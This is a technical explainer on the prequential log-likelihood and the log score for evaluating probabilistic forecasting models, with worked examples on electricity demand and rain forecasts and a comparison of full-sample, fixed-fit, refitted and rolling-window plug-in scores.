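# Prequential log-likelihood for choosing among forecasting models, with known and with estimated parameters

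## Background: probability forecasts, fitted models and held-out data

The prequential log-likelihood scores models that make probability forecasts. Before each outcome in a sequence, the model assigns a probability density to its possible values. The score is the sum of the natural logarithms of the densities at the values that occurred, so a higher score means that the model gave more probability to what happened. "Prequential" is a contraction of "predictive sequential". Each forecast uses only data that came before the outcome it predicts.

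The total log-likelihood is easy to compute but harder to interpret, because most models have estimated parameters, and its meaning depends on which data were used to estimate them.

### Points, intervals and densities

Suppose a utility wants to forecast a small town's electricity demand for tomorrow. A point forecast is a single number, say 100 megawatt-hours. An interval forecast is a range with a stated probability, say 90% for demand between 84 and 116. A predictive density spreads probability over every possible value, for instance as a normal curve with mean 100 and standard deviation 10. The density yields both the point forecast and the interval forecast, but many other densities would yield the same two. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, argue that forecasts reduce uncertainty but rarely remove it, so they should be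 probability distributions.

If $p$ is the predictive density and $y$ the outcome, the log score is

$$\ln p(y).$$

Suppose demand is 110. The normal curve has density 0.0242 there, for a log score of −3.72. A wider forecast with the same mean and a standard deviation of 20 scores −4.04, so the narrow forecast leads by 0.32. If demand had been 130, the narrow forecast would have scored −7.72 and the wide one −5.04. The narrow forecast would then have trailed by 2.68, so one surprising day can erase the lead an overconfident forecast builds over several ordinary days.

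These numbers are in nats. A forecast that scores 1 nat higher than another gave the outcome about 2.7 times the density. Only differences between scores are informative, because the unit of measurement shifts all the scores equally. In kilowatt-hours, every density above would be a thousand times smaller and every log score 6.9 lower, but the gaps would be the same. For events and counts, a probability replaces the density. A forecast of an 80% chance of rain scores ln 0.8 = −0.22 if it rains and ln 0.2 = −1.61 if it stays dry.

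### Models, members and forecasting systems

Grünwald and Kotłowski (2010), in *Prequential Plug-In Codes that Achieve Optimal Redundancy Rates*, point out that information theorists commonly use the word "model" for a single distribution and statisticians for a whole family of them. In the statistician's sense, a parametric model is a family $\{M_\theta\}$ with one distribution for each value of the parameter $\theta$. For example, all normal distributions together form a family whose parameters are the mean and the standard deviation. The normal distribution with mean 100 and standard deviation 10 is one member of that family.

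A member can issue forecasts as it stands, but the family cannot until someone decides how to handle $\theta$. A forecasting system is a rule that makes this decision and turns past data into the next forecast. Philip Dawid's *Fundamentals of Prequential Analysis* defines the term broadly, so that it includes a weather forecaster who makes a fresh judgement each morning without a formal rule, as well as a rule that always uses whichever of several models has done best so far. For a parametric family, Dawid describes two main kinds of system. A plug-in system estimates $\theta$ from the data so far and treats the estimate as the true value. A Bayesian system averages the forecasts of all the members, weighting each by its posterior probability given the data so far.

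Two utilities may both say that they use the normal model, while one estimates the mean from the last thirty days and the other from ten years of records. They use the same family of distributions but different forecasting systems, so their scores will differ. A log score evaluates a sequence of forecasts, and therefore the system that issued them. The statement "the normal model scored −372 nats" is incomplete without a description of how the parameters got their values.

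### Fitting and overfitting

The likelihood of $\theta$ is the density that the member $M_\theta$ assigns to the data already observed, regarded as a function of $\theta$. If the days are independent of one another, this density is a product over days, and its logarithm is a sum:

$$\ell(\theta)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_\theta(y_i).$$

The maximum-likelihood estimate $\hat\theta$ is the parameter value that makes $\ell(\theta)$ largest. It gives the member of the model family with the best log score on the days used for fitting. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) observe in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that this is a special case of choosing parameters by their average score on the data.

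Maximum likelihood chooses the parameters that best fit the observed data, so a fitted model's log-likelihood on those data usually overstates how well it will forecast new data. Suppose a utility records a town's demand on five days as 96, 108, 101, 93 and 112, and the true distribution is normal with mean 100 and standard deviation 10. The maximum-likelihood estimates are a mean of 102 and a standard deviation of 7.1. Over the five days, the fitted distribution has a total log-likelihood of −16.91 nats and the true distribution −17.48, a difference of 0.56. The fitted distribution could not have scored lower than the true one, because the maximization covered every normal distribution. On new days, the true distribution averages −3.722 nats a day and the fitted one −3.907, so the fitted distribution scores 0.185 nats a day lower on average until the utility refits it.

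This adaptation to chance features of the data is called overfitting, and extra parameters allow more of it. A family with a separate mean for each day could fit all five values exactly. Its log-likelihood would then grow without limit as its standard deviation shrank towards zero, but the fitted means would provide no forecast for day six.

The usual remedy is to fit the model on one part of the data, the training data, and score it on another, the held-out data. The model was not fitted to the held-out outcomes, so its score on them is a fairer guide to its performance on new ones. This protection weakens when the same held-out data are reused. A forecaster who tries thirty models on one held-out month and reports the best has indirectly fitted to that month too. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for biomedical and applied research, uses one held-out portion to choose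 among candidate models and reserves another, which influences no choice, for the final assessment.

### Why the split follows the calendar

A random split works when observations are independent, but in time-ordered data neighbouring days resemble each other. If the utility trains on Monday and Wednesday and tests on Tuesday, the model is fitted to Wednesday's data, which would not have been available when a real forecast for Tuesday was due. *Series-wise Cross-validation for Global Time Series Forecasting* (2026) reports wide agreement that, in most forecasting settings, the test observations should be more recent than the training observations.

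Future data can also enter training in less obvious ways. *bioLeak* (2026), which presents a software package for detecting such leaks, warns about preprocessing that uses later observations. For example, dividing each day's demand by the average of the whole record uses data from the test period. *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting* (2025) measured a related fault in LSTMs, neural networks that learn from short windows of a series. If the analyst cuts the series into overlapping windows before splitting it into training and test sets, some training windows contain values from the test period. The leak had the largest effect on ten-fold cross-validation, which forecasts each tenth of the data with a model trained on the other nine tenths. In some set-ups it changed the measured error by more than 20.5%. That figure is for LSTMs, and the effect on other models may be larger or smaller.

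With a single cut-off date, the result depends on whatever happened after that date. Analysts therefore often repeat the exercise at a series of later and later cut-offs, which *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) describes as widely accepted best practice. If there is a cut-off before every outcome, the procedure is prequential. The tutorial abstract *Prequential Analysis* notes an advantage over ordinary cross-validation, which is that no two observations can help to forecast each other. Both methods keep an observation out of its own forecast, but cross-validation may use Monday's observation to forecast Tuesday's and Tuesday's to forecast Monday's.

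### What an honest score has to do

The 0.185 nats a day that the utility lost through its fit is an instance of the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If the distribution $P$, with density $p$, generates the data and the forecaster uses $M$, with density $m$, the divergence is

$$D(P\,\|\,M)=E_P\big[\ln p(Y)-\ln m(Y)\big],$$

the expected log score lost per outcome by forecasting with $M$. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions agree.

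Two forecasts that miss the true probability by the same amount can have different expected log scores. If the true chance of rain is 80%, a forecast of 90% scores on average 0.044 nats a day worse than a forecast of 80%, while a forecast of 70% scores only 0.026 nats worse. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) proves that, for events with two outcomes, whichever of two equally wrong forecasts is closer to even odds has the better expected log score.

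A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster can do no better, on average, than to report the distribution that she believes. Write $S(P,Q)$ for the expected score of the forecast $P$ when the outcomes come from $Q$. With scores as rewards, Gneiting and Raftery's condition is

$$S(Q,Q)\ \ge\ S(P,Q)\quad\text{for all } P \text{ and } Q,$$

and the rule is strictly proper if equality holds only for $P=Q$. For the log score, the difference between the two sides is exactly $D(Q\,\|\,P)$, so the log score is strictly proper.

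Adding up the densities themselves, without taking logarithms, can reward a forecaster for misstating the distribution. Gneiting and Raftery show that this "linear score" is improper, and their counterexample applies to the town's demand. If demand is normal with mean 100 and standard deviation 10, forecasting that distribution scores 0.028 a day on average. Forecasting that demand will certainly fall between 95 and 105, with equal density throughout, scores 0.038, even though demand falls outside that range on 62% of days. The log score would give this second forecast minus infinity, the logarithm of zero, on the first such day.

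So far the true distribution has been a member of the family. A model is misspecified if it is not, that is, if $P\notin\{M_\theta\}$. Real demand might have a long upper tail from heat waves, which no normal curve can match. The best that estimation can then aim for is the nearest member, with parameter

$$\theta^*=\arg\min_\theta D(P\,\|\,M_\theta),$$

and a daily loss of $D(P\,\|\,M_{\theta^*})$ remains however much data the utility collects. Nearest does not mean close in every respect. In the one-parameter families that Grünwald and Kotłowski study, which include the Poisson distributions for counts, the nearest member has the same mean as $P$ but may have quite the wrong variance. With outcomes that depend on one another, Dawid adds, even the best parameter value typically depends on the sequence that happened to occur, though the maximum-likelihood estimate still closes in on it.

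### Rival measures and signs

Three other measures are alternatives to the log score. The mean squared prediction error (MSPE) is the average squared difference between the point forecast and the outcome. Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside a model's forecast intervals of a stated level. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is the squared difference between the forecast's cumulative distribution function and a step function that jumps from 0 to 1 at the outcome, integrated over all values.

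Below, a higher log score is better, a lower MSPE or CRPS is better, and coverage should match the stated level. Sign conventions vary in the literature. Gneiting and Raftery treat all scores as rewards, so they put a minus sign in front of the CRPS. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, treat scores as penalties, so their logarithmic score is $-\ln p(y)$, and they report that most recent work does the same. This negated log score is also called "log loss" or the "ignorance score". Comparing scores across papers therefore requires checking the sign convention.

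### Two routes to the same sum

The statistician I. J. Good proposed the logarithmic score in 1952. In the 1980s, Dawid and Jorma Rissanen each took the step from scoring given probabilities to scoring a model that must learn its parameters along the way. Dawid (1984), in *Present Position and Potential Developments*, set out the prequential approach as a theory of statistics based on assessing forecasts. Rissanen was working on data compression and had introduced the minimum description length principle in 1978. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019) summarizes this principle as the view that the best explanation of some data is their shortest description. An outcome to which a model gives probability $p$ takes about $-\ln p$ nats to encode, so a model that forecasts well also compresses well. According to Grünwald and Kotłowski, Dawid and Rissanen independently arrived at the same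 procedure, which is to estimate the parameters from the outcomes so far, use the estimate to forecast or encode the next outcome, and repeat. Rissanen's total code length is Dawid's total log score with the sign reversed.

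## The log-likelihood as a running total of forecast scores

The total that Dawid and Rissanen both arrived at is easiest to understand when the parameters are known. Each competing model is then a single probability distribution for the whole sequence of outcomes, and its prequential log-likelihood equals its ordinary log-likelihood by the chain rule of probability.

### From one joint density to a series of forecasts

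For two days, the definition of a conditional density gives $p(y_1,y_2)=p(y_1)\,p(y_2\mid y_1)$. A third day multiplies this by $p(y_3\mid y_1,y_2)$, and so on. Write $y_{1:t}$ for the first $t$ outcomes. Taking logarithms after $n$ days turns the product into a sum:

$$\ln p(y_{1:n})=\sum_{t=1}^{n}\ln p(y_t\mid y_{1:t-1}).$$

The left side is the log of the density that the model gave to the whole record. Each term on the right is the log score of the model's forecast for one day, given all the earlier days. The two sides are equal for every joint distribution, even if it is false or the days are dependent. In Dawid's view, likelihood is therefore useful even when none of the models is true, because it measures how well each one forecast.

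Conditioning on earlier days can matter a great deal. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, describes a sequence of 10,000 binary digits that repeats 0001. A model of fair coin tosses has a log-likelihood of −6,931 nats on this sequence. A model of independent digits, each with a 75% chance of being 0, matches the proportion of zeros but not their order, and reaches −5,623. A model in which a 1 follows every three zeros forecasts each digit with certainty and scores 0, the highest total possible.

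The same identity covers held-out data. If the first $m$ outcomes are training data, dropping their terms from the sum leaves

$$\sum_{t=m+1}^{n}\ln p(y_t\mid y_{1:t-1})=\ln p(y_{m+1:n}\mid y_{1:m}),$$

which is the log density of the held-out block given the earlier data. It equals the log-likelihood of the full record minus that of the training data. *Log predictive density score estimation in the presence of outliers* (2026) explains why analysts of Bayesian models often drop the early terms: those terms depend most on the choice of prior distribution, and the later ones come from a model that the first observations have already steadied.

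### Four days of weather

Suppose two models forecast whether it will rain on each of four days. Model A assigned probabilities of 0.8, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.5 to the weather that occurred, and Model B assigned it 0.7 every day.

| Day | A's probability | B's probability | B's lead that day (nats) | Likelihood ratio so far, B to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | −0.134 | 0.875 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.7 | +0.154 | 1.021 |
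| 3 | 0.9 | 0.7 | −0.251 | 0.794 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.7 | +0.336 | 1.112 |

A's probabilities multiply to 0.216 and B's to 0.240, so the totals are −1.53 and −1.43 nats. B's total is higher by 0.105 nats, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 1.11.

Both models gave the observed weather an average probability of 0.7, so their probabilities have the same sum. B has the higher total log score because that score is the log of the product of the probabilities, and numbers with a fixed sum have their largest product when they are equal. On day 3, A's probability was 0.2 above B's, and A gained 0.251 nats on B. On day 4, it was 0.2 below, and A lost 0.336 nats to B. A model whose probabilities vary more than its rival's therefore needs a higher average probability to match the rival's score.

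### The likelihood ratio as a gambler's capital

Suppose a bookmaker sells bets at A's probabilities to a gambler who believes B. On day 1, A puts the chance of rain at 80% and B puts it at 70%. A ticket that pays £1 if it rains therefore costs 80p, and one that pays £1 if it stays dry costs 20p. The gambler splits £1 according to B's probabilities, spending 70p on rain and 30p on dry weather. It rains, so her £1 becomes 0.70/0.80 = £0.875. Dry weather would have turned it into 0.30/0.20 = £1.50. By the bookmaker's probabilities, her expected return is 0.8 × 0.875 + 0.2 × 1.50 = £1, so he regards the bet as fair.

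If she stakes everything she has in the same way each day, the last column of the table shows her capital. She has 79p after day 3 and finishes with £1.11. Shafer (2023), in *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis*, describes the general form of this strategy, known as Kelly betting. Against a forecaster with density $p$, a gambler with density $q$ buys the payoff $q(Y)/p(Y)$. The price is 1, the payoff's expected value under $p$.

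The gambler never borrows, so she can make a large gain only from outcomes to which her model gave more probability than the bookmaker's did. Dawid and Vovk, in *Prequential probability*, argue that if her capital grew without limit, it would discredit the bookmaker as the worse forecaster. A finite gain is weaker evidence, and a gain of 11p over four days could easily be luck. *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* (2019) says one advantage of betting language is that everyone can see the winner may simply have been lucky.

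Longer records can produce much larger ratios. In Shafer's example of an event that happened in 70 of 100 trials, a constant forecast of 70% beats a constant forecast of 50% by 8.2 nats, which would have multiplied a gambler's money about 3,700 times. But the betting interpretation requires the gambler to fix her probabilities before each outcome, and Shafer calculated the 70% from the outcomes, so nobody could have known to place that bet.

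### Why the true distribution wins on average

The log score is strictly proper because the Kullback-Leibler divergence is positive unless the forecast matches the true distribution. The proof of that fact takes one line. For every positive number $x$, $\ln x\le x-1$, with equality only at $x=1$, because the logarithm's curve lies below its tangent at that point. Let $Q$, with density $q$, generate the outcome, and let $p$ be any forecast density. Putting $x=p(Y)/q(Y)$ and averaging over $Q$ gives

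$$E_Q\big[\ln p(Y)-\ln q(Y)\big]\;\le\;E_Q\!\left[\frac{p(Y)}{q(Y)}\right]-1\;=\;\int_{q>0}p(y)\,dy-1\;\le\;0.$$

The integral is at most 1 because it is the probability that the forecast gives to the region where outcomes can occur. Both inequalities become equalities only if $p$ and $q$ agree except on a set of outcomes with probability zero. The left side is $-D(Q\,\|\,P)$, which completes the proof.

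In practice nobody knows $q$, and neither model is likely to match it. A comparison of two models does not need it. If their densities are $m_A$ and $m_B$, then

$$E_Q\big[\ln m_A(Y)-\ln m_B(Y)\big]=D(Q\,\|\,M_B)-D(Q\,\|\,M_A),$$

because the term $E_Q[\ln q(Y)]$ appears in both divergences and cancels. The observed difference in log scores therefore estimates how much closer one model is to the truth than the other, although neither distance is known. When days depend on one another, the same equation holds each day, with $Q$, $M_A$ and $M_B$ standing for the distributions of that day's outcome given the past.

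*Estimating real-world probabilities* (2020), a study of forecasts for financial prices, cites a result of Bao, Lee and Saltoğlu that the method with the highest total log score is the nearest to the true density in Kullback-Leibler terms, even if every model is wrong. That is safe to say of expected scores or very long records, but over a short record a method further from the true density can easily score highest.

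Suppose the town's daily demand is normal with mean 100 and standard deviation 10, independently from day to day. Models A and B both have the right standard deviation, but A has a mean of 103 and B has a mean of 95. Their divergences from the true distribution are 0.045 and 0.125 nats a day, so A should gain 0.08 nats a day on B on average. But the daily difference has a standard deviation of 0.8 nats, ten times its mean. The chance that A, the better model, is behind is still 29% after 30 days and about 3% after a year.

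### Only the probability of the outcome counts

Many scoring rules are strictly proper, so propriety alone is not a reason to choose the log score over the others. The log score is also local, meaning it depends only on the probability or density the forecast gave to the outcome that occurred.

Suppose one forecaster gives rain 50%, snow 40% and dry weather 10%, while another gives 50%, 25% and 25%. If it rains, their log scores are equal because both gave rain the same probability. Their Brier scores, also called quadratic scores, differ. *Minimum scoring rule inference* (2014) writes the Brier score as a penalty equal to the squared difference between 1 and the outcome's probability, plus the squares of all the other probabilities. The first forecaster's penalty is 0.42 and the second's is 0.375. The second does better because that forecaster spread the remaining 50% more evenly, although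 neither snow nor dry weather occurred.

With more than two possible outcomes, the log score is essentially the only proper score that is local in this sense. Dawid, Lauritzen and Parry (2011), in *Proper local scoring rules on discrete sample spaces*, state the result precisely. With scores as rewards, such a rule must have the form

$$S(P,x)=a(x)+\lambda\ln p_x,\qquad \lambda>0.$$

The term $a(x)$ is the same for every forecaster and $\lambda$ only changes the unit, so neither affects a ranking.

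A short argument shows where the logarithm comes from. Let $s_i(p)$ be the reward when outcome $i$ occurs after a forecast that gave it probability $p$. A forecaster whose beliefs are $q_1,q_2,\dots$ chooses her forecast to maximize $\sum_i q_i\,s_i(p_i)$. At the best forecast, she cannot gain by moving a sliver of probability from one outcome to another, so $q_i\,s_i'(p_i)$ must be the same for every $i$. If the rule is proper, her best forecast is her belief, and therefore

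$$q_1\,s_1'(q_1)=q_2\,s_2'(q_2)=q_3\,s_3'(q_3)=\cdots$$

for every possible set of beliefs. Now hold $q_1$ fixed and move probability between outcomes 2 and 3. The first product does not change, so $q_2\,s_2'(q_2)$ cannot change either, whatever the value of $q_2$. It must equal some constant $\lambda$. Then $s_2'(q)=\lambda/q$, and the function with that slope is $\lambda\ln q$ plus a constant.

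The argument fails when there are only two outcomes, because $q_2=1-q_1$ and neither probability can change without the other. The quadratic reward $-(1-p)^2$ then also passes the test, since both products equal $2q_1(1-q_1)$. Locality is therefore no reason to prefer the log score when forecasting rain against no rain.

The argument above assumes that the reward has a derivative. Shuford, Albert and Massengill also assumed this when they proved a version of the result in 1966, but *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring* (2022) shows that the assumption is unnecessary. For densities, Waghmare and Ziegel derive the matching result for differentiable scores. More rules qualify as local if a score may also use the slope and curvature of the density at the outcome. One is the Hyvärinen score, which is useful in practice because it works for densities known only up to a constant factor.

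Bernardo (1979), in *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, considered locality a virtue. According to *Local proper scoring rules of order two* (2011), he held that a scientist's conclusions should be judged solely by the probability they gave to a small interval around the true value. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) also favours local scores, but concedes that the definition of locality does not settle whether it is a virtue.

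Each day's log score depends only on the probability given to the outcome that occurred, but the other probabilities also matter to people who use the forecast. A council that sends out snowploughs whenever the chance of snow exceeds 30% would have wasted money by following the first forecaster. Her probabilities for snow still affect her total, because they are scored on the days when it snows. If she regularly overstates the chance of snow, she must also understate the chance of something else, and she loses nats whenever that other outcome occurs. This argument works best when the outcomes are categories. For quantities such as demand, the log score takes no direct account of how far a forecast missed, which is the main reason some forecasters prefer the CRPS.

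### The prequential principle

Dawid and Vovk's weak prequential principle is related to locality but applies to the whole sequence of forecasts rather than a single one. Under this principle, an assessment of a forecaster should depend only on the forecasts she issued and the outcomes that followed, not on how she would have forecast after other outcomes.

Suppose two forecasters each give a 50% chance of rain on Monday. It rains, and both then give 80% for Tuesday. If Monday had been dry, the first would have given 20% for Tuesday and the second 60%. Both made the same forecasts for the same weather, so they get the same log score. But before Monday, their overall probabilities of rain on Tuesday were 50% and 70%. Dawid and Vovk use such overall probabilities as an example of what the prequential principle forbids. A test that compared them with the weather would distinguish between the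 forecasters because of what they would have forecast after a dry Monday, even though Monday was wet.

Their other example is the ordinary significance level, the probability under the model of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Calculating it requires the model's probabilities for sequences that did not occur, so it depends on forecasts the model never issued. Dawid and Vovk show, however, that for some test statistics this dependence fades as the record grows, which is what their strong prequential principle requires.

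Part of the case for the weak principle is practical. A weather forecaster who makes up her mind each morning may have no rule that determines what she would have said in other circumstances, so a method that needs those hypothetical forecasts cannot assess her. Dawid also treats forecasting systems as black boxes and judges them by their performance, however attractive or implausible the theory behind them. The principle thus allows a fair comparison between a physical model, a statistical model and a person.

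The log score satisfies the prequential principle because of the chain rule. A model's joint density for the observed sequence is the product of the forecast densities it issued along the way, and its densities for other sequences do not affect the score. Squared error and interval coverage also satisfy the principle, so the principle alone is not enough to choose between these measures.

The principle also excludes information that a cautious user might want. Suppose two demand models issued the same forecasts throughout a mild year, but one would forecast negative demand in a heat wave. Their scores are equal, so the principle gives no reason to prefer either one based on that year. An engineer choosing a model for next summer should still look at the models' formulas. The principle applies to assessing past forecasts, and choosing a model for new conditions can reasonably draw on other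 knowledge.

A more serious gap is that a list of forecasts and outcomes does not show whether the forecasts came first. An analyst who adjusted a model after seeing the outcomes could produce an excellent list. Dawid therefore adds a separate condition, "no peeping", which requires the forecaster to commit to each forecast before seeing its outcome. This condition holds automatically when the parameters are known, but when the analyst has to estimate them, whether it holds depends on which data she uses.

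### When two densities are comparable

A likelihood ratio makes sense only if both models give densities for the same quantity on the same scale. Changing the units for every model shifts all their scores equally, so it does not affect the comparison.

Trouble starts when one model forecasts a transformed outcome. Analysts often model the logarithm of demand, because it keeps forecasts positive. If $Z=g(Y)$ for an increasing or decreasing function $g$, the two densities are related by

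$$p_Y(y)=p_Z\big(g(y)\big)\,\lvert g'(y)\rvert.$$

The last factor, called the Jacobian, accounts for how $g$ stretches or squeezes the scale. For $g(y)=\ln y$ it equals $1/y$, so the log score on the original scale is $\ln p_Z(\ln y)-\ln y$.

On a day when demand is 110, a normal forecast with mean 100 and standard deviation 10 has a log score of −3.72. A rival forecast says that the logarithm of demand is normal with mean ln 100 and standard deviation 0.1. Its density at ln 110 gives a log score of +0.93, an apparent lead of 4.65 nats. Subtracting ln 110 = 4.70 converts this to a score for demand itself, −3.77, which puts the rival 0.05 nats behind. Over 100 such days, omitting this term would create a false lead of more than 400 nats. If both models forecast the logarithm, the analyst can leave the term out, since it depends only on the outcome and cancels from the difference.

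A density and a probability are not comparable either, because a density is relative to an underlying measure. In Waghmare and Ziegel's definition, this measure is length for continuous quantities and a count for discrete ones. Suppose the utility records demand in whole megawatt-hours, and a discrete model gives 110 a probability of 0.03. The normal forecast's density there is 0.0242 per megawatt-hour, which looks slightly worse, or 24.2 per gigawatt-hour, which looks far better. The discrete model's probability is 0.03 in either unit. To make the forecasts comparable, the utility can convert the density into a probability for the interval from 109.5 to 110.5, which it would record as 110. That probability is 0.0242 in any unit, so the discrete model leads by 0.21 nats.

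Rounded data can also distort a comparison between two continuous models. A modeller could take each whole number's probability and concentrate it in an interval 0.001 wide around that number. The density at every recorded value would be a thousand times higher, which would raise the log-likelihood by 6.9 nats a day without any better knowledge of demand. A narrower interval would raise it further. Converting both densities into probabilities for the rounding intervals removes the advantage. The same problem arises with quantities that are often exactly zero, such as daily rainfall.

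Finally, both totals must cover the same outcomes. *Models and Selection Criteria for Regression and Classification* (2013) includes a version of the chain rule that scores forecasts of input-response pairs. For the utility, that version would score a model on its forecasts of both temperature and demand. The resulting total would be of little use for comparing that model with one that takes the temperature as given and forecasts only demand.

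### Forecasts several steps ahead

The chain rule requires a forecast of each outcome given all the outcomes before it. A week-ahead forecast does not use the outcomes of the six days in between. If the utility issues one every day, it can still add up the log scores, but the total is no longer the log density of the record.

The error can be large. Suppose two models both treat daily changes in demand as independent and normally distributed with standard deviation 10, but the mean change is 0 in one model and 2 in the other. The difference between their log scores on a week-ahead forecast is then exactly the sum of the seven one-day differences for that week. A total of overlapping week-ahead scores therefore counts each day's difference seven times, except near the ends of the record. A lead of 2 nats in the one-day scores, which is a likelihood ratio of about 7, becomes 14 nats, which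 could be misread as a likelihood ratio of about 1.2 million.

This is because the gambler multiplies her winnings by staking the proceeds of one bet on the next. If on Monday she bets on an outcome for the following Monday, her money is tied up for a week and she cannot stake it on Tuesday.

Each week-ahead score is still proper on its own, and the average difference between two models' scores still estimates the difference between their week-ahead forecasts' Kullback-Leibler divergences from the truth. Comparing models separately at each horizon is therefore reasonable. *Cutting Feedback in Misspecified Copula Models* (2023) does this for economic forecasts, computing a separate log score for each variable at every horizon from one to eight quarters. Because real models are misspecified, one model may score best at one quarter ahead and another at eight.

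An analyst who wants a total that behaves like a likelihood can use forecasts that do not overlap, as *Estimating real-world probabilities* does. The outcome of each forecast is then known before the next forecast begins. This makes the sample much smaller, since a year of daily data contains only 52 separate week-ahead forecasts.

Another option is to score the whole path. *Adaptive Variable Selection for Sequential Prediction in Multivariate Dynamic Models* (2019) uses the joint density of the next $k$ months to find models that balance short-term and longer-term forecasting. By the chain rule, the log density of a path is the sum of $k$ one-month scores. Paths that start every month overlap, so each month's score enters the total $k$ times, and the method gives each path score a weight of $1/k$. For a single joint distribution with known parameters, the weighted total equals the ordinary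 one-month total, apart from the months at either end of the record. Path scores can favour a different model from separate week-ahead or year-ahead scores, because only a path forecast includes the dependence between successive outcomes.

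## Which data the plugged-in estimates come from

A model with known parameters has a single log-likelihood for a given record. If an analyst has to estimate the parameters, the log-likelihood depends on whether the estimates come from the whole record, an early part of it, or the data before each forecast. On average, it is lower than under the true parameters when the estimates come from earlier data, and higher when they come from the whole record.

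### Four versions of the same sum

Suppose a record has $N$ outcomes. The analyst sets aside the first $n_0$ as training data and scores the remaining $m=N-n_0$. Every version of the plug-in score has the form

$$\sum_{t=n_0+1}^{N}\ln p_{\hat\theta}(y_t\mid y_{1:t-1}),$$

and the versions differ only in the data behind $\hat\theta$. Write $\hat\theta_{a:b}$ for the maximum-likelihood estimate from outcomes $a$ to $b$. The last column of the table gives the data behind the forecast for day 60 when $N=100$ and $n_0=10$.

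| Plug-in score | Estimate used to forecast $y_t$ | Data behind the estimate for day 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Full-sample | $\hat\theta_{1:N}$ | days 1 to 100 |
| Fixed-fit | $\hat\theta_{1:n_0}$ | days 1 to 10 |
| Refitted | $\hat\theta_{1:t-1}$ | days 1 to 59 |
| Rolling-window, length $w=10$ | $\hat\theta_{t-w:t-1}$ | days 50 to 59 |

Hansen (2010), in *A Winner's Curse for Econometric Models*, uses the econometricians' names for three of these: the fixed, recursive (refitted) and rolling schemes.

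Software does not always follow this usage. The R function in *predict rolling* moves through the test data one outcome at a time, but by default it does not re-estimate the model, so its "rolling" forecasts are fixed-fit forecasts. An optional setting re-estimates the model after every outcome. The rolling-window procedure that MathWorks describes re-estimates each model in every window. Two analysts who both report a rolling evaluation may therefore have computed different scores.

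The refitted score also needs a first estimate. For example, in a normal model with an unknown standard deviation, the maximum-likelihood standard deviation after one day is zero, so any different value on day two gets a log score of minus infinity. Grünwald and de Rooij (2018), in *Asymptotic Log-loss of Prequential Maximum Likelihood Codes*, avoid such failures by adding an invented outcome to the data before the first forecast. They point out that leaving the first few outcomes unscored is equivalent, with those outcomes taking the place of the invented one.

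### Why the full-sample score measures fit

The chain rule holds for every value of $\theta$, including one that an analyst has estimated. If the full-sample score covers the whole series, it is therefore

$$\sum_{t=1}^{N}\ln p_{\hat\theta_{1:N}}(y_t\mid y_{1:t-1})=\ln p_{\hat\theta_{1:N}}(y_{1:N})=\max_\theta\,\ell(\theta),$$

the maximized log-likelihood. Writing it as a sum of daily terms does not turn those terms into forecasts. Nobody could have issued the forecast for day 60 before day 100, because the estimate depends on days 60 to 100. The score breaks Dawid's "no peeping" condition and is not prequential.

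Full-sample plug-in probabilities are not the probabilities of any forecaster, because they can add up to more than 1. Suppose the chance of rain is the same unknown number on each of two days. If it rains on both, the maximum-likelihood estimate is 100%, and the plug-in probability of that record is 1. If both days are dry, the estimate is 0%, and the plug-in probability is again 1. If only one day is wet, the estimate is 50%, and each of the two possible records gets probability 1/4. The probabilities of the four records therefore add up to 2.5. In the betting scheme, the corresponding tickets would cost £2.50, so a gambler with £1 could not have bought them.

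The fixed-fit, refitted and rolling-window scores do not have this fault. The analyst could have calculated each forecast density the day before, so the product of these densities is a joint density for the scored outcomes and integrates to 1. All three scores are prequential, although the fixed-fit score uses parameter estimates that are not updated after outcome $n_0$.

### Gains and losses relative to the true parameters

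How far does each score depart from what the true parameters would have scored on the same outcomes? The simplest case is a normal distribution with an unknown mean $\mu$ and a known variance of 1. Write an outcome as $y_t=\mu+\varepsilon_t$ and an estimate of the mean as $\mu+e$. The gain from using the estimate in place of the true mean is then

$$\ln p_{\mu+e}(y_t)-\ln p_\mu(y_t)=\tfrac12\varepsilon_t^2-\tfrac12(\varepsilon_t-e)^2=e\,\varepsilon_t-\tfrac12e^2.$$

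The term $-\tfrac12e^2$ lowers the log-likelihood when the estimated mean is wrong. The term $e\,\varepsilon_t$ is positive when the estimate and the outcome fall on the same side of the true mean.

If the estimate is the average of $n$ earlier outcomes, $e$ and $\varepsilon_t$ are independent, so $e\,\varepsilon_t$ averages zero. The expected value of $e^2$ is $1/n$, so the forecast loses $1/(2n)$ nats on average.

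If the estimate is the average of all $N$ outcomes, it includes $y_t$ and is pulled slightly toward the outcome it is then used to "forecast". Because $e$ includes $\varepsilon_t/N$, the product $e\,\varepsilon_t$ has an expected value of $1/N$. The expected loss from using the wrong mean is $1/(2N)$, which leaves an expected gain of $1/(2N)$.

The same argument works for a correct model with $p$ parameters if it is regular. This means that the log density is smooth in the parameters, that the true value $\theta_0$ is not at the edge of its range, and that the data can identify every parameter. For independent outcomes and an estimate from $n$ of them, a second-order expansion gives

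$$\ln p_{\hat\theta}(y_t)-\ln p_{\theta_0}(y_t)\;\approx\;g_t^{\top}d-\tfrac12\,d^{\top}I\,d,\qquad d=\hat\theta-\theta_0 .$$

Here $g_t$ is the gradient of $\ln p_\theta(y_t)$ at $\theta_0$, and $I$ is the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the log density curves on average. In a correct model, $I$ is also the covariance matrix of $g_t$. In large samples, $d$ is approximately $I^{-1}$ times the average of the $n$ gradients, so its covariance matrix is $I^{-1}/n$ and $d^{\top}I\,d$ has expected value $p/n$. The product $g_t^{\top}d$ has expected value $p/n$ if $y_t$ is one of the $n$ outcomes used in the fit and zero if it comes later. The expected gain is therefore $p/(2n)$ for an outcome used in the fit and $-p/(2n)$ for a later one.

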